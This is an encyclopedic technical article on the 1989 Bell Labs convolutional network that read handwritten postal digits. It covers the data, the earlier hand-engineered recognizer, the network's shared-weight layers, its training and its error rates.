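# Yann LeCun's 1989 Bell Labs convolutional network for handwritten zip codes

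## The postal digits and the hand-designed system that came first

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) is a paper by Yann LeCun, Bernhard Boser, John Denker, Donnie Henderson, Richard Howard, Wayne Hubbard and Lawrence Jackel, all of AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. It appeared in the first volume of *Neural Computation* and describes a neural network that reads single handwritten digits from US mail. The network classifies a small grey-level image as one of the ten digits. LeCun and his colleagues chose the network's structure by hand, and it learned the rest from examples. It misclassified 5.0 percent of digits outside its training data.

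Most researchers at the time used learning for a smaller part of the job. According to Martin and Pittman, who were also training networks to read handwriting in 1989, developers usually chose features, such as the presence of a stroke or a curve, by intuition and experiment, and then let a learning method sort characters by those features. The Bell Labs group had built a digit reader that way a year earlier. Five of the 1989 paper's seven authors, all but LeCun and Boser, had worked on it. The paper on that earlier system ended with a warning against the approach that the 1989 paper took.

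### Units, weights and learning from examples

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple element, the unit. A unit takes in several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a squashing function f, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within a fixed range:

y = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

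The output y then becomes an input to other units. In a digit reader, the first inputs are the brightness values of the image, and the last layer has ten units, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output. Units between the input and the output are called "hidden" units. The weights and biases determine what the network does. They are random at the start of training, so the network's first answers are random too.

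Backpropagation works out how to change the weights. E measures how far the ten outputs are from the right answer for one image. For every unit, the method computes a number δ, the rate at which E changes as that unit's sum changes. For the output units, δ follows directly from the difference between actual and desired output. For a unit further back, the method multiplies the δ of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of f at the unit's own sum. One backward pass therefore gives δ for every unit. The effect of a weight on E is the receiving unit's δ times the sending unit's output. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers E, and repeats this over thousands of images.

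A network with enough adjustable weights can fit the peculiarities of its examples, much as a student can memorize the answers to last year's exam. Researchers therefore adjust the weights on a training set and measure errors on a separate test set. Accuracy on examples outside the training set is called generalization, which is what matters for a machine that has to read new mail.

### From the envelope to a 16 by 16 image

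Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a conference paper by the same seven authors, describe the data. The collection holds 9,298 digits from zip codes on real mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Many different people wrote them, with all sorts of pens and very different amounts of care. The group used 7,291 digits for training and kept 2,007 for testing. (For LeNet-1, the smaller successor network that this conference paper presents, they added 3,349 printed digits in 35 fonts.)

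Contractors for the Postal Service located the zip code on the envelope, converted the scan to pure black and white, and cut the code into separate digits. A typical digit image was about 40 by 60 pixels. The Bell Labs group then removed stray marks and shrank the digit to fit a 16 by 16 grid, scaling width and height by the same factor so that a thin 1 stayed thin. A digit that fills a 40 by 60 image shrinks by a factor of 3.75, to about 11 pixels wide and 16 high, so each new pixel covers around fourteen old ones. Because some of those may be black and others white, the small image contains greys although the original had none. Finally, the group rescaled the greys to run from -1 to 1, and the 1989 network received the resulting 256 numbers as input.

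Much of the problem of reading a zip code had to be solved before the network received an image. In the abstract of the 1989 paper, LeCun and colleagues write that "a single network learns the entire recognition operation", but that operation starts from the normalized image. Hand-designed methods outside the network found the code and separated, cleaned and scaled the digits. LeCun and colleagues concede in the conference paper that some of these steps are very hard. Separating the digits would be fairly easy if each were one connected piece of ink that touched none of its neighbours, but in real handwriting some digits are broken and some touch.

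The cutting therefore went wrong fairly often, and the group kept the badly cut digits in the data. Broken 5s were a particular problem, presumably because many people draw the top bar as a separate stroke, which a program can easily take for something else. Both the training set and the test set also contain numerous images that are ambiguous, unclassifiable or wrongly labeled. A wrong label in the training set pushes the weights in the wrong direction, though a few thousand good examples can outweigh it. A wrong label in the test set causes a correct answer to be counted as an error, so even a perfect reader would have a measured error rate above zero.

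Human performance gives some idea of how low the error rate on these digits can go. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) reports two experiments in which people read the same 2,007 test digits, with error rates of 2.5 percent and 1.51 percent. Neither figure is very solid. The first comes from a proprietary report that outsiders cannot easily check. The second rests on four people reading sheets of about 120 digits each, in an experiment that had two major flaws of method, according to the 2007 report. Still, both figures suggest that a careful human gets dozens of these digits "wrong".

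### Whether the data survive, and how they differ from MNIST

The original digits probably still exist. A set with the same split of 7,291 and 2,007, the same 16 by 16 format and the same range from -1 to 1 has circulated for years as the "zip code data" of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. R Documentation's *zip.train*, the manual page for a copy in a current statistics package, credits the neural network group at AT&T's research labs for the data and thanks LeCun by name. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, believed that the original data no longer existed, so he used digits from another collection.

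Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets and models, distributes a set with the identical split under the name "USPS" but attributes it to a different source, asking users to cite a 1994 paper by Jonathan Hull on a database for handwriting research. Hull's database, known as CEDAR, appears to have different contents. *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, a 1997 survey by Guyon, Haralick, Hull and colleagues, lists nearly 28,000 isolated characters and digits from postal addresses in CEDAR and about 21,000 further digits from zip codes. The two collections are easy to confuse because both consist of handwriting from American envelopes, but the exact match in numbers and the credit to AT&T favour the Bell Labs origin.

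The notes that accompany the textbook's files describe the digits as "deslanted", meaning that someone had straightened leaning digits before scaling them, but the Bell Labs conference paper mentions only removing stray marks and scaling. Either the group passed on a copy that it had prepared differently, or one of the descriptions is imprecise. So the digits themselves very likely survive, but the exact pixel values that the 1989 network received may not. This matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because straightening removes a kind of variation that the original network may have had to handle by itself.

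The postal digits are also easy to confuse with MNIST, the later and much better known collection that Karpathy used as a substitute. In *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they assembled it from two US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit fitted into a 20 by 20 box. No writer appears in both the training and test sets.

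The bigger difference is how the digits were written. As Guyon and colleagues recount, the Census employees filled in boxes on a form, with instructions to keep the digits from touching each other or the edges. The people who addressed the Buffalo envelopes did not know a computer would study their handwriting. Such conditions affect scores a good deal. In a NIST competition, most entrants had trained on the Census staff's neat digits, and performance fell significantly on students' sloppier ones, which is why MNIST mixes the two. LeNet-1 got 1.7 percent wrong on MNIST but about 4.6 percent on the handwritten postal digits. Part of that gap must come from MNIST's much larger training set, but error rates on the two collections are still not directly comparable.

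### The 1988 recognizer

The earlier Bell Labs system used digits from the same post office, and its dataset later became part of the 1989 dataset. Denker, Gardner and colleagues presented the system in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* at a 1988 conference in Denver. Their plan was to remove information from each image that didn't help identify the digit, then extract the information that did, and only then train a classifier.

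The program first scaled each digit to fit a rectangle of 20 by 32 pixels and removed its slant in the same step. To measure the slant, it took the position (x, y) of every inked pixel relative to the centre, and added up the products xy to get M_xy and the squares y² to get M_yy. In a digit that leans to the right, the ink near the top lies mostly right of centre and the ink near the bottom mostly left, so M_xy is large. The program then replaced each x with x − (M_xy/M_yy)·y, which slid the rows sideways until M_xy was zero. The group chose this shear over a rotation because people slant their digits much more often than they rotate them.

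The program next removed differences in pen thickness, which carry no information about the digit. It thinned each stroke to a line by deleting pixels from its edges over several passes. To decide which pixels to delete, it laid small templates, typically 5 by 5, over every position in the image. A template might require three inked pixels in one row and three blank ones in the row above, the pattern found at the top edge of a thick horizontal stroke. Each inked pixel where there should be ink added 1 to the template's score, and each inked pixel where there should be a blank subtracted 5, so one misplaced pixel outweighed three correct ones. If any template's score passed its threshold, the program deleted the pixel under the template's centre. The templates had to be designed carefully, because a stroke two pixels thick would vanish if it lost pixels from both sides at once, and the digit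 would break apart.

Once the digit had been reduced to thin lines, the program looked for features. Biologists had found that cells in the visual system respond to lines and the ends of lines, so the group drew 49 templates by hand, each 7 by 7 pixels, to detect them. One template detected the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke by requiring ink in the middle and a horseshoe of blank pixels around it. Scanning each template across the image produced a feature map, which recorded where that feature occurred. The group then used logical rules to merge the maps into 18. For example, it combined two detectors for slightly different right-hand ends into one that fired if either did, and combined other pairs into detectors for long arcs that fired only if both did.

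The maps were still as large as the image and far more precise than necessary. Detecting the end of a stroke requires looking closely at the pixels, but afterwards a rough position, such as the upper left, is enough. The program therefore reduced each of the 18 maps to a coarse grid of 3 by 5 cells, which gave 270 numbers per digit.

This was the first stage that involved learning. The group tried a range of classifiers on these numbers, including standard statistical methods that compare a new digit with stored examples. Neural networks gave "rather mediocre" results early in the project, but a network with 40 hidden units outperformed the other classifiers once the preprocessing was good and the training set was large.

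The finished system misread about 6 percent of the digits. It could also reject a digit when its highest output was too close to the second highest, and when it rejected 14 percent of the digits, it misread only 1 percent of the rest. The Post Office had good reason to care about the second figure, because sorting a rejected envelope by other means costs less than sending it to the wrong city. These rates are per digit, and a zip code has at least five. If errors and rejections were independent across digits, a 6 percent error rate would spoil about 27 percent of five-digit codes. With rejection, about 5 percent of the accepted codes would contain an error, but more than half of all codes would include at least one rejected digit. The real figures were probably somewhat better, because badly written digits tend to occur together on the same envelope. Denker and colleagues believed that their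 results were among the best on this data, but the system was still some way from sorting mail unaided.

To test whether the preprocessing helped, the group also gave the network and the two best statistical methods the raw black-and-white image as 256 bits, without thinning or feature extraction. All three made at least five times as many errors as before. If the 6 percent result was the baseline, the network must have misread around 30 percent. The raw images contained nearly as many numbers as the feature grids (256 against 270), so input size can hardly explain the gap. The group concluded that without careful engineering "a direct adaptive network attack would not succeed", but added that engineering without learning would have been excruciating.

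This conclusion is convincing for the three classifiers tested, but the experiment did not justify extending it to learning from pixels in general. None of the three was built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, or to treat a stroke end in one corner as the same kind of feature as a stroke end in another. The hand-designed stages supplied that knowledge by scanning each template over the whole image and then blurring the positions. In principle, a network could have the scanning built into its connections and still learn the templates. The 1989 paper tried this, with layers of learned templates in place of the 49 drawn by hand.

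## How the layers work: local receptive fields, shared weights and undersampling

The 1989 network passes the 256 grey values of an image through three hidden layers, H1, H2 and H3, to ten output units. H1 and H2 contain the learned templates, while H3 and the output layer are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. *Hierarchical Constrained Automatic Learning Network for Character Recognition* (1991), a patent by four of the paper's seven authors, including Denker and Howard, gives some details that the 1989 paper leaves out.

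### One unit of a feature map

A feature map in H1 is a grid of 8 by 8 units. The unit in row i and column j computes

y(i, j) = f( b(i, j) + Σ w(u, v) · x(2i + u, 2j + v) )

where x is the image, w is the map's 5 by 5 kernel, and the sum runs over all 25 combinations of u and v from 0 to 4. The squashing function is f(a) = A tanh(Sa), which stays between −A and A. The formula contains all three of the design's constraints. The sum covers 25 pixels instead of 256, so each unit has a local receptive field. The weights w do not depend on i or j, so all 64 units share them. The factor 2 moves the patch two pixels for each step from one unit to the next, which is the undersampling.

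Suppose a patch contains a thin vertical stroke, with ink as +1 and blank paper as −1. All five rows of the patch are then the same, and so are all five rows of this made-up kernel:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Kernel | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The middle column contributes 5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1, and the two outer columns contribute 10 × (−0.1) × (−1) = 1. With a bias of −0.5, the sum is 1.5, and with A and S both set to 1, the output is tanh(1.5), about 0.91. On blank paper, the middle column contributes −1, so the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is about −0.46. A patch of solid ink gives the same output. The unit therefore detects thin vertical strokes. Mathematicians call a weighted sum that slides across an image a convolution, hence the name "convolutional network".

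Backpropagation needs only a small change to keep the shared weights equal. For each kernel weight, it calculates how the weight's use at each of the 64 positions affects the error, as if each position had its own separate weight. It then adds the 64 results and uses the total to adjust the shared weight.

### The reasons for the three constraints

A fully connected layer has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Strokes, corners and line ends are arrangements of neighbouring pixels, so restricting each unit to a small patch directs learning towards these patterns. Later layers can combine them into larger shapes.

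The network shares weights because a detector that is useful in one part of the image is probably useful in others. One reason, according to Le Cun and colleagues, is that a digit's distinctive features shift slightly from their usual places when someone writes it in a distorted way. Without sharing, the network would have to learn to detect a vertical stroke 64 separate times, and it would learn this badly wherever the training set had few vertical strokes.

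The undersampling follows the same reasoning as the coarse grids of 1988, that once a unit has detected a feature, its approximate position is enough. H1 turns the image's 256 numbers into 768, so it does not compress the image overall. It represents twelve kinds of feature, but with less precise positions.

### The layers and their parameters

H1 has twelve feature maps of 64 units each, for a total of 768 units. Each unit has 25 connections to the image and one to its bias, so the layer has 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections. The units in a map share one kernel of 25 weights but have separate biases, so the layer has only 12 × 25 + 768 = 1,068 free parameters.

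Patches at the edge of the image extend past it, so the network surrounds the image with a border of −1, the value of blank paper. The patent describes a border two pixels wide but gives the enlarged image as 18 by 18. This must be a mistake, because two pixels on each side make 20 by 20, and an 18 by 18 image fits only seven patches in a row when the step is two pixels.

H2 also has twelve maps, but each is only 4 by 4, for a total of 192 units. Each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 patch at the same position in eight different H1 maps, with separate weights for each map. It therefore has 8 × 25 = 200 inputs and a bias. The layer has 192 × 201 = 38,592 connections, controlled by 12 × 200 = 2,400 weights and 192 biases. Where a patch extends past the edge of an H1 map, the inputs are zero.

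Each H2 unit's 5 by 5 patches in H1 correspond to a larger area of the image. Five neighbouring H1 units in a row cover 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 pixels, so an H2 unit away from the edge depends on a 13 by 13 area of the 16 by 16 image. That area is large enough to contain a whole loop or most of a small digit.

The 30 units of H3 each take input from all 192 units of H2 and share no weights, so the layer has 30 × 193 = 5,790 connections and as many parameters. The ten output units add 10 × 31 = 310 more of each.

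| Layer | Units | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 256 | – | – |
| H1 | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| H2 | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| H3 | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,256 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

H1 and H2, the two scanning layers, have about 91 percent of the network's connections and therefore do most of the computing, but they have only 38 percent of the free parameters. Most of the free parameters are in H3, which is fully connected.

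### Differences from a present-day convolutional layer

Units in the same feature map of the 1989 network share a kernel, but each has its own bias. In most convolutional layers today, they share the bias too. The programmer raphaelsenn (2025), in *LeNet-1*, a re-implementation of the 1989 network despite its title, notes this difference from the standard layer in the software library PyTorch. The separate biases make up almost three quarters of the parameters in H1. With one bias per map, H1 and H2 would need 24 biases instead of 960, and the whole network would have 8,824 free parameters. Separate biases also loosen the assumption that a detector is equally useful everywhere, because training can make a unit in the corner respond less readily than one in the centre.

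The 1989 network also differs from later ones in having no separate pooling layer. Later networks, including LeNet-1, often apply the kernel at every position and then merge neighbouring outputs, for example by averaging them. The 1989 network instead applies the kernel at every other position in each direction. Applying the H1 kernels at all 256 positions would take four times as many multiplications, and the group thought a separate pooling layer would require too much computation. The drawback is that skipping positions loses information that averaging would partly preserve.

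Each H2 map uses eight of the twelve H1 maps, whereas a present-day layer normally combines all the maps of the layer before. The 1989 paper does not specify which eight, so people rebuilding the network have had to guess. In the patent, H1 maps 9 to 12 feed every H2 map, and the other eight form a ring: H2 maps 1 to 3 also use H1 maps 1 to 4, H2 maps 4 to 6 use 3 to 6, H2 maps 7 to 9 use 5 to 8, and H2 maps 10 to 12 use 7, 8, 1 and 2. Denker and colleagues expected neighbouring H2 maps to learn similar operations because they would receive similar error signals, and expected H1 maps 9 to 12 to learn coarser features. They don't report testing whether this happened. Connecting every H2 map to all twelve H1 maps would add 1,200 weights.

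### What happens when the digit moves

Le Cun and colleagues write that shifting the input shifts the feature map but otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is only approximately true of the 1989 network. It is nearly exact for the first layer of LeNet-1, where the units in a map share a bias, the kernel moves one pixel at a time, and a wide border surrounds the digit.

If the vertical stroke from the example moves two pixels to the right, the next unit along receives the same patch that the first unit had, and computes the same weighted sum of 2. But if that unit's bias is −1.5 instead of −0.5, its output is 0.46 instead of 0.91, so the feature becomes weaker as it moves across the map.

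A one-pixel move is worse because the stroke disappears from the map. The stroke now lies in the fourth column of the first unit's patch and the second column of the next unit's, and the made-up kernel has zeros in both columns. Both units therefore output −0.46, the same as for blank paper. The real effect is probably milder, since trained kernels are unlikely to be this sharp and the eleven other maps may still respond to the stroke. But any shift by an odd number of pixels produces patches that no unit received before.

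The borders cause further changes. In each H1 map, 28 of the 64 units have patches that extend past the image, and in each H2 map, 12 of the 16 units have patches that extend past H1. An H2 map moves by a whole unit only when the image moves by four pixels, a quarter of its width, and a digit that fills the frame cannot move that far without being cut off. Even a perfect shift in H2 would change the sums in H3, which has separate weights for every position. The scanning layers make shifted digits easier to recognize, but the network still has to learn from examples that a shifted 7 is a 7.

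Approximate behaviour may have been good enough for the postal digits. Scaling each digit to fit the frame had already removed most of the variation in overall position, leaving variation within the digit, such as a higher or lower crossbar. LeCun and Bengio argue in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* that no normalization can be perfect and that distinctive features will always vary somewhat in position. Undersampling is best suited to small displacements of a single stroke.

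### Free parameters and the five small networks

Baum and Haussler (1989) described how people usually trained networks at the time: choose a network by an educated guess, fit as many of the training examples as possible, and hope that the result generalizes. They noted that it doesn't always. The Bell Labs group tried to make generalization more likely by reducing the number of free parameters. A network with fewer parameters has fewer ways to fit the examples by accident, so a good fit is better evidence that it has found the real pattern. But the network must still be able to represent the right answer.

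With the same units but full connections between all layers, the 1989 network would have 351,124 free parameters. Restricting the connections reduces this to 64,660, and sharing weights reduces it to 9,760. That is still more than the 7,291 training images, so the parameter count alone could not guarantee good generalization. In the patent, Denker and colleagues also claim that their design reduces the training data and training time "proportionally", but they give no experiment to support this.

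LeCun had tested the idea on a small scale in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989). He started with twelve drawings of each digit, made with a computer mouse, and placed each of the 120 drawings at four neighbouring horizontal positions. This gave 480 black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. He trained five networks on 320 of these images and tested them on the other 160. All five learned the training set perfectly, so their performance differed only on the test images.

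| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free parameters | Test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, local | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two, local, sharing in the first | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two, local, sharing in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

This appears at first to support the argument, since the network with the fewest free parameters did best. Net-2 also fits the argument in one respect, because its test results varied widely between training runs. LeCun concluded that the network was too big and could fit the training set in many ways, some of which worked better than others on new images.

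But the number of parameters explains the scores poorly. Net-2 has more parameters than Net-1 and still scored higher. Net-3 has almost 2,000 fewer parameters than Net-2 but scored only 1.5 points higher. Net-4 has just 94 fewer than Net-3 but scored 5.5 points higher, which cut the errors nearly in half, and Net-5 gained another 4.4 points with 72 fewer. These last two steps changed the kind of constraint. Weight sharing let the network have more feature maps for about the same number of parameters, and it ensured that a feature learned at one position was available at the others. It seems that a constraint helps when it is true of the task, and that the lower parameter count is partly a by-product.

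The data also favoured weight sharing. The test images were chosen at random, and nothing suggests that LeCun kept all four copies of a drawing in the same set. If he did not, about 97 percent of the test images had at least one shifted copy in the training set, and the experiment mostly measured whether a network could recognize a familiar drawing at a new horizontal position, a task that suits shared weights. That would make it much weaker evidence about unfamiliar handwriting than the group's later comparison with a fully connected network on the postal digits.

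### Recent theory on how much data each constraint saves

A fully connected network can represent everything that a convolutional one can, by setting the unwanted weights to zero and giving shared weights equal values. So a proof that the fully connected network needs more data must take the training method into account. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues do this for gradient descent and similar methods in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024). In their model, an image consists of k separate patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the others contain only noise. The network has to tell whether the image contains the pattern or its negative.

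"Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks" analyzes a task in which an image has k patches of d inputs each and the pattern to be recognized can appear in any patch. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise level, it proves that a convolutional network needs at most about k + d examples. A locally connected network, which has the same patches but separate weights for each, needs at least kd, and a fully connected one at least k²d. The fully connected network needs k times as many examples to find out which inputs belong together, and k times as many again to learn the pattern separately in every patch. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing the second. With the dimensions of an H1 map, k = 64 and d = 25, the three expressions come to 89, 1,600 and 102,400. These figures show how large the savings can be, but they are not predictions for the postal digits,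 since H1's patches overlap and a digit consists of several features whose arrangement matters.

The benefit of weight sharing depends on whether the same pattern can appear anywhere in the input. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, analysed a task in which the answer depends on a few neighbouring inputs at a fixed place. Locally connected networks, which don't share weights, learn this task as well as convolutional ones, so the convolutional networks' advantage over fully connected ones comes entirely from locality. Handwritten digits fall between these two cases, because vertical strokes occur in many places but a horizontal bar at the top means something different from one at the bottom.

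In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) study how training progresses by having a small convolutional network label random inputs and training other networks to reproduce its labels. When the inputs at different positions are unrelated, a locally connected network goes through the same stages of learning as a convolutional one but takes exactly P times as long, where P is the number of positions. This is because, for each example, backpropagation sums the corrections from all P positions for a shared kernel, while a separate kernel is corrected only from its own position. Kernel size has a smaller effect, with a kernel larger than the task requires increasing the number of examples needed by a logarithmic factor.

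Nearby positions in real images are strongly related, and Mori and Weber find that this can reduce or even reverse the advantage of sharing weights. A convolutional network makes similar errors at related positions, and these add up, whereas the errors of a locally connected network's separate kernels tend to cancel. When each network trains at its best learning rate, the locally connected one performs better early on, but the convolutional one performs better in the long run. The postal digits have both related pixels and wrong labels, so these complications presumably affected the 1989 network too. But Mori and Weber's model uses each example only once, whereas the Bell Labs group went through a small training set many times. Repetition increases the risk of memorization, which probably strengthens the case for sharing weights.

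## Training the network and measuring its errors

LeCun and colleagues trained all 9,760 free parameters together on the 7,291 training digits. They went through the set 23 times, for a total of 167,693 image presentations. This took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, or about one and a half seconds per presentation.

### Targets and starting weights

For each training image, the target was +1 for the output unit of the correct digit and −1 for the other nine. The error E was the mean of the squared differences between the ten outputs y and their targets t:

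E = (1/10) Σ (y_k − t_k)²

Suppose the image shows a 3, the unit for 3 outputs 0.6, the unit for 8 outputs −0.2, and the other eight units output −1. Then E = (0.4² + 0.8²)/10 = 0.08. The network's answer is correct, but training still adjusts the weights to bring the two outputs closer to their targets.

Targets of +1 and −1 would be a problem for a plain tanh, which approaches these values but never reaches them. Training would keep increasing the weights and push the units onto the flat parts of the curve, where the slope is almost zero and backpropagation passes back almost no correction. A scaled tanh, f(a) = A tanh(Sa), avoids this. The 1989 paper does not give A and S, but LeCun's later networks used A = 1.7159 and S = 2/3, so that a sum of 1 produces an output of 1. At that point the curve still has about two thirds of its maximum slope.

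The starting weights were small random numbers. They had to be random because units that start with identical weights tend to receive identical corrections and so never learn different features. Under the paper's formula, each weight appears to come from a uniform distribution between −2.4/F and 2.4/F, where F is the number of inputs to the unit. An H1 unit with 25 inputs would then start with weights of at most 0.096 in magnitude, and an H2 unit with 200 inputs with weights of at most 0.012. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, their weighted sum stays between −2.4 and 2.4, which keeps the unit off the flattest parts of its activation curve.

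### A correction after every image

For a kernel weight w(u, v) in H1, backpropagation adds up the effects at all 64 positions in the feature map. The effect at each position is the unit's δ times the pixel that the weight multiplies there:

∂E/∂w(u, v) = Σ δ(i, j) · x(2i + u, 2j + v)

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j) in the map. Suppose only two positions matter and the pixel is +1 at both. If δ is −0.3 at one and +0.1 at the other, the total is −0.2, so training increases the weight, even though this makes the output slightly worse at the second position. The learned kernel is therefore a compromise between all the places where the network uses it. Each bias belongs to a single unit, so its derivative is just that unit's δ.

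LeCun and his colleagues adjusted the weights after every image instead of averaging the corrections over the whole training set. Corrections from single images are erratic, but the method is efficient when many images are similar. If a training set contained ten copies of every image, averaging would take ten times as long to produce the same correction, while updating after every image would make ten times as many corrections in that time. They believed this kind of redundancy was why LeNet-1 needed only 30 passes.

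The derivative gives the direction in which to change a weight, but not how far to go. Newton's method, a standard technique in numerical mathematics, also uses the second derivative h, which measures how sharply the error curve bends. If the curve is a parabola, a step equal to the slope divided by h leads straight to the lowest point. The full method needs a second derivative for every pair of weights, which would be about 95 million numbers for this network. LeCun and his colleagues used only one per weight, and an approximation that is always positive, since a negative value would reverse the step and increase the error. A common form of the rule is

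change in w = −η · (∂E/∂w) / (h + μ)

where η sets the overall step size and μ is a small constant that prevents huge steps where h is close to zero.

This adjustment probably helps most with shared weights. The slope and curvature for an H1 kernel weight both combine effects from 64 positions, while an H3 weight has only one, so a single step size could easily be too large for one weight and too small for the other. Still, the group did not think the method made training dramatically faster.

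### Errors and rejected digits

After 23 passes, the network misclassified 10 of the training digits (0.14 percent) and 102 of the test digits (5.0 percent). The mean squared error was 0.0025 on the training set and 0.018 on the test set. With a test set of this size, chance could move the error rate by about one percentage point either way.

The group also measured how many digits the network would have to reject to get only 1 percent of the rest wrong. Harvey Mudd College's *Additional Applications of Backpropagation* describes a rule like the one from 1988, which rejects a digit if its highest outputs are about the same. A digit with outputs of 0.9 for a 4 and −0.8 for a 9 would pass, but one with 0.3 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 9 would probably be rejected. According to KubeDojo's *The Convolutional Breakthrough*, the network had to reject 12.1 percent of the test digits to meet the 1 percent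 target.

The network rejected about 243 digits and accepted about 1,764, of which it misread around 18. The rule therefore caught about 84 of the 102 errors, but it also rejected about 159 digits that the network had read correctly. The difference between the two highest outputs was evidently a useful but rough measure of confidence.

The 12.1 percent figure is weakened by the group's choice of threshold using the test set. A post office would have to fix the threshold before seeing the mail, and a threshold that gives exactly 1 percent error on one set of digits will give somewhat more or less on another. Because the result depends on only about 18 errors, the error rate on new mail could easily have been 0.6 or 1.4 percent. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of digits would have avoided this. The problem is a little worse for LeNet-1, whose rejection rule had three thresholds, also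 chosen on the test set: a minimum for the highest output, a maximum for the second highest, and a minimum difference between them.

### The fully connected network

To see whether the constraints helped, the group trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 40 units on the same digits. Each of its 40 × 257 + 10 × 41 = 10,690 connections had its own weight, so it had about 10 percent more free parameters than the convolutional network.

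| | 1989 network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 9,760 | 10,690 |
| Connections | 64,660 | 10,690 |
| Test error | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Rejected for 1% error on the rest | 12.1% | 19.4% |

The 3.1-point difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the two networks have nearly the same number of free parameters, the parameter count can't explain it either.

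The comparison with a fully connected network doesn't show which part of the 1989 network's design made the difference, because the 1989 network also has three hidden layers instead of one and does about six times as much computation per image. A fairer test of local connections and weight sharing would have compared networks of the same depth and tried several sizes of fully connected network.

The plain network's 8.1 percent error rate is also surprisingly good for a network without convolution or hand-designed features. The 1988 network that received raw black-and-white digits must have misread around 30 percent of them. Several things had changed by 1989, including the grey levels, the scaling, the amount of data and the training method, and the published results do not separate their effects. Most of the improvement in learning from pixels seems to have come from these changes, and the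 constraints then removed well over a third of the remaining errors.

### Bad cuts, wrong labels and human readers

The best breakdown of the remaining errors is for LeNet-1, which the group tested on the same handwritten digits. LeNet-1 made about 92 errors. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of them to badly separated digits and another quarter to wrong labels, where the network had presumably read the digit correctly. Some of the other images were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network was wrong for no apparent reason.

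The training set probably had wrong labels too. If about 23 of the 2,007 test digits were mislabeled, a similar share of the training set would be more than 80 digits. Yet the 1989 network's output differed from the label on only 10 training digits, so it had probably memorized most of the wrong labels. That would mean it had enough free parameters to memorize individual images, even with shared weights.

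Two readers, Jane Bromley and Eduard Sackinger, averaged an error rate of 2.5 percent on the test set, or about 50 digits. The network made about twice as many errors. Wrong labels counted against the readers as well as the network, so the network had less room to improve than its 5.0 percent error rate suggests, and much of that improvement depended on separating the digits properly.

### Speed on a signal-processing chip

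Training took days, but reading a digit with the finished weights takes a single forward pass, which is almost entirely multiplication and addition. Digital signal processors, chips designed for tasks such as filtering sound, are good at these operations. Le Cun and colleagues ran LeNet-1 on a commercial board with AT&T's DSP-32C, which could do up to 12.5 million multiply-and-add operations per second. The board sat in a personal computer with a video camera. The computer captured the image, converted it to black and white and separated the digits, and the chip scaled and classified them.

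The whole system read 10 to 12 digits, or about two zip codes, per second. Scaling the digits was the slowest step. The chip classified more than 30 already scaled digits per second. LeNet-1 has 98,442 connections, about 50% more than the 1989 network, so the 1989 network should have run at least as fast.

Sackinger, Boser and Jackel describe a board the group later built, which combined the same signal processor with ANNA, a chip that did part of its arithmetic with analog circuits. The board ran neural networks 10 to 100 times faster than the signal processor alone.

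### Martin and Pittman's contrary result

At the same time, Martin and Pittman found in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* that the structure of a network hardly mattered. They had 40,000 digits from the amount field of real bank checks, each scaled to a grey-level image of 15 by 24 pixels, and used 4,000 for testing and between 100 and 35,200 for training. They also collected 8,600 capital letters that more than 110 people had written with a stylus on a flat screen.

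They first varied the size of networks with one hidden layer. For digits, these networks had 50, 170 or 383 hidden units and between 18,560 and 142,103 free parameters, but the smaller ones did not generalize better. They then compared three kinds of network with two hidden layers: a fully connected one with 62,210 free parameters, one with local receptive fields and 77,250 parameters, and one with local receptive fields, shared weights and only 4,857 parameters. Local receptive fields and shared weights improved accuracy only slightly, and mostly when the training set was small.

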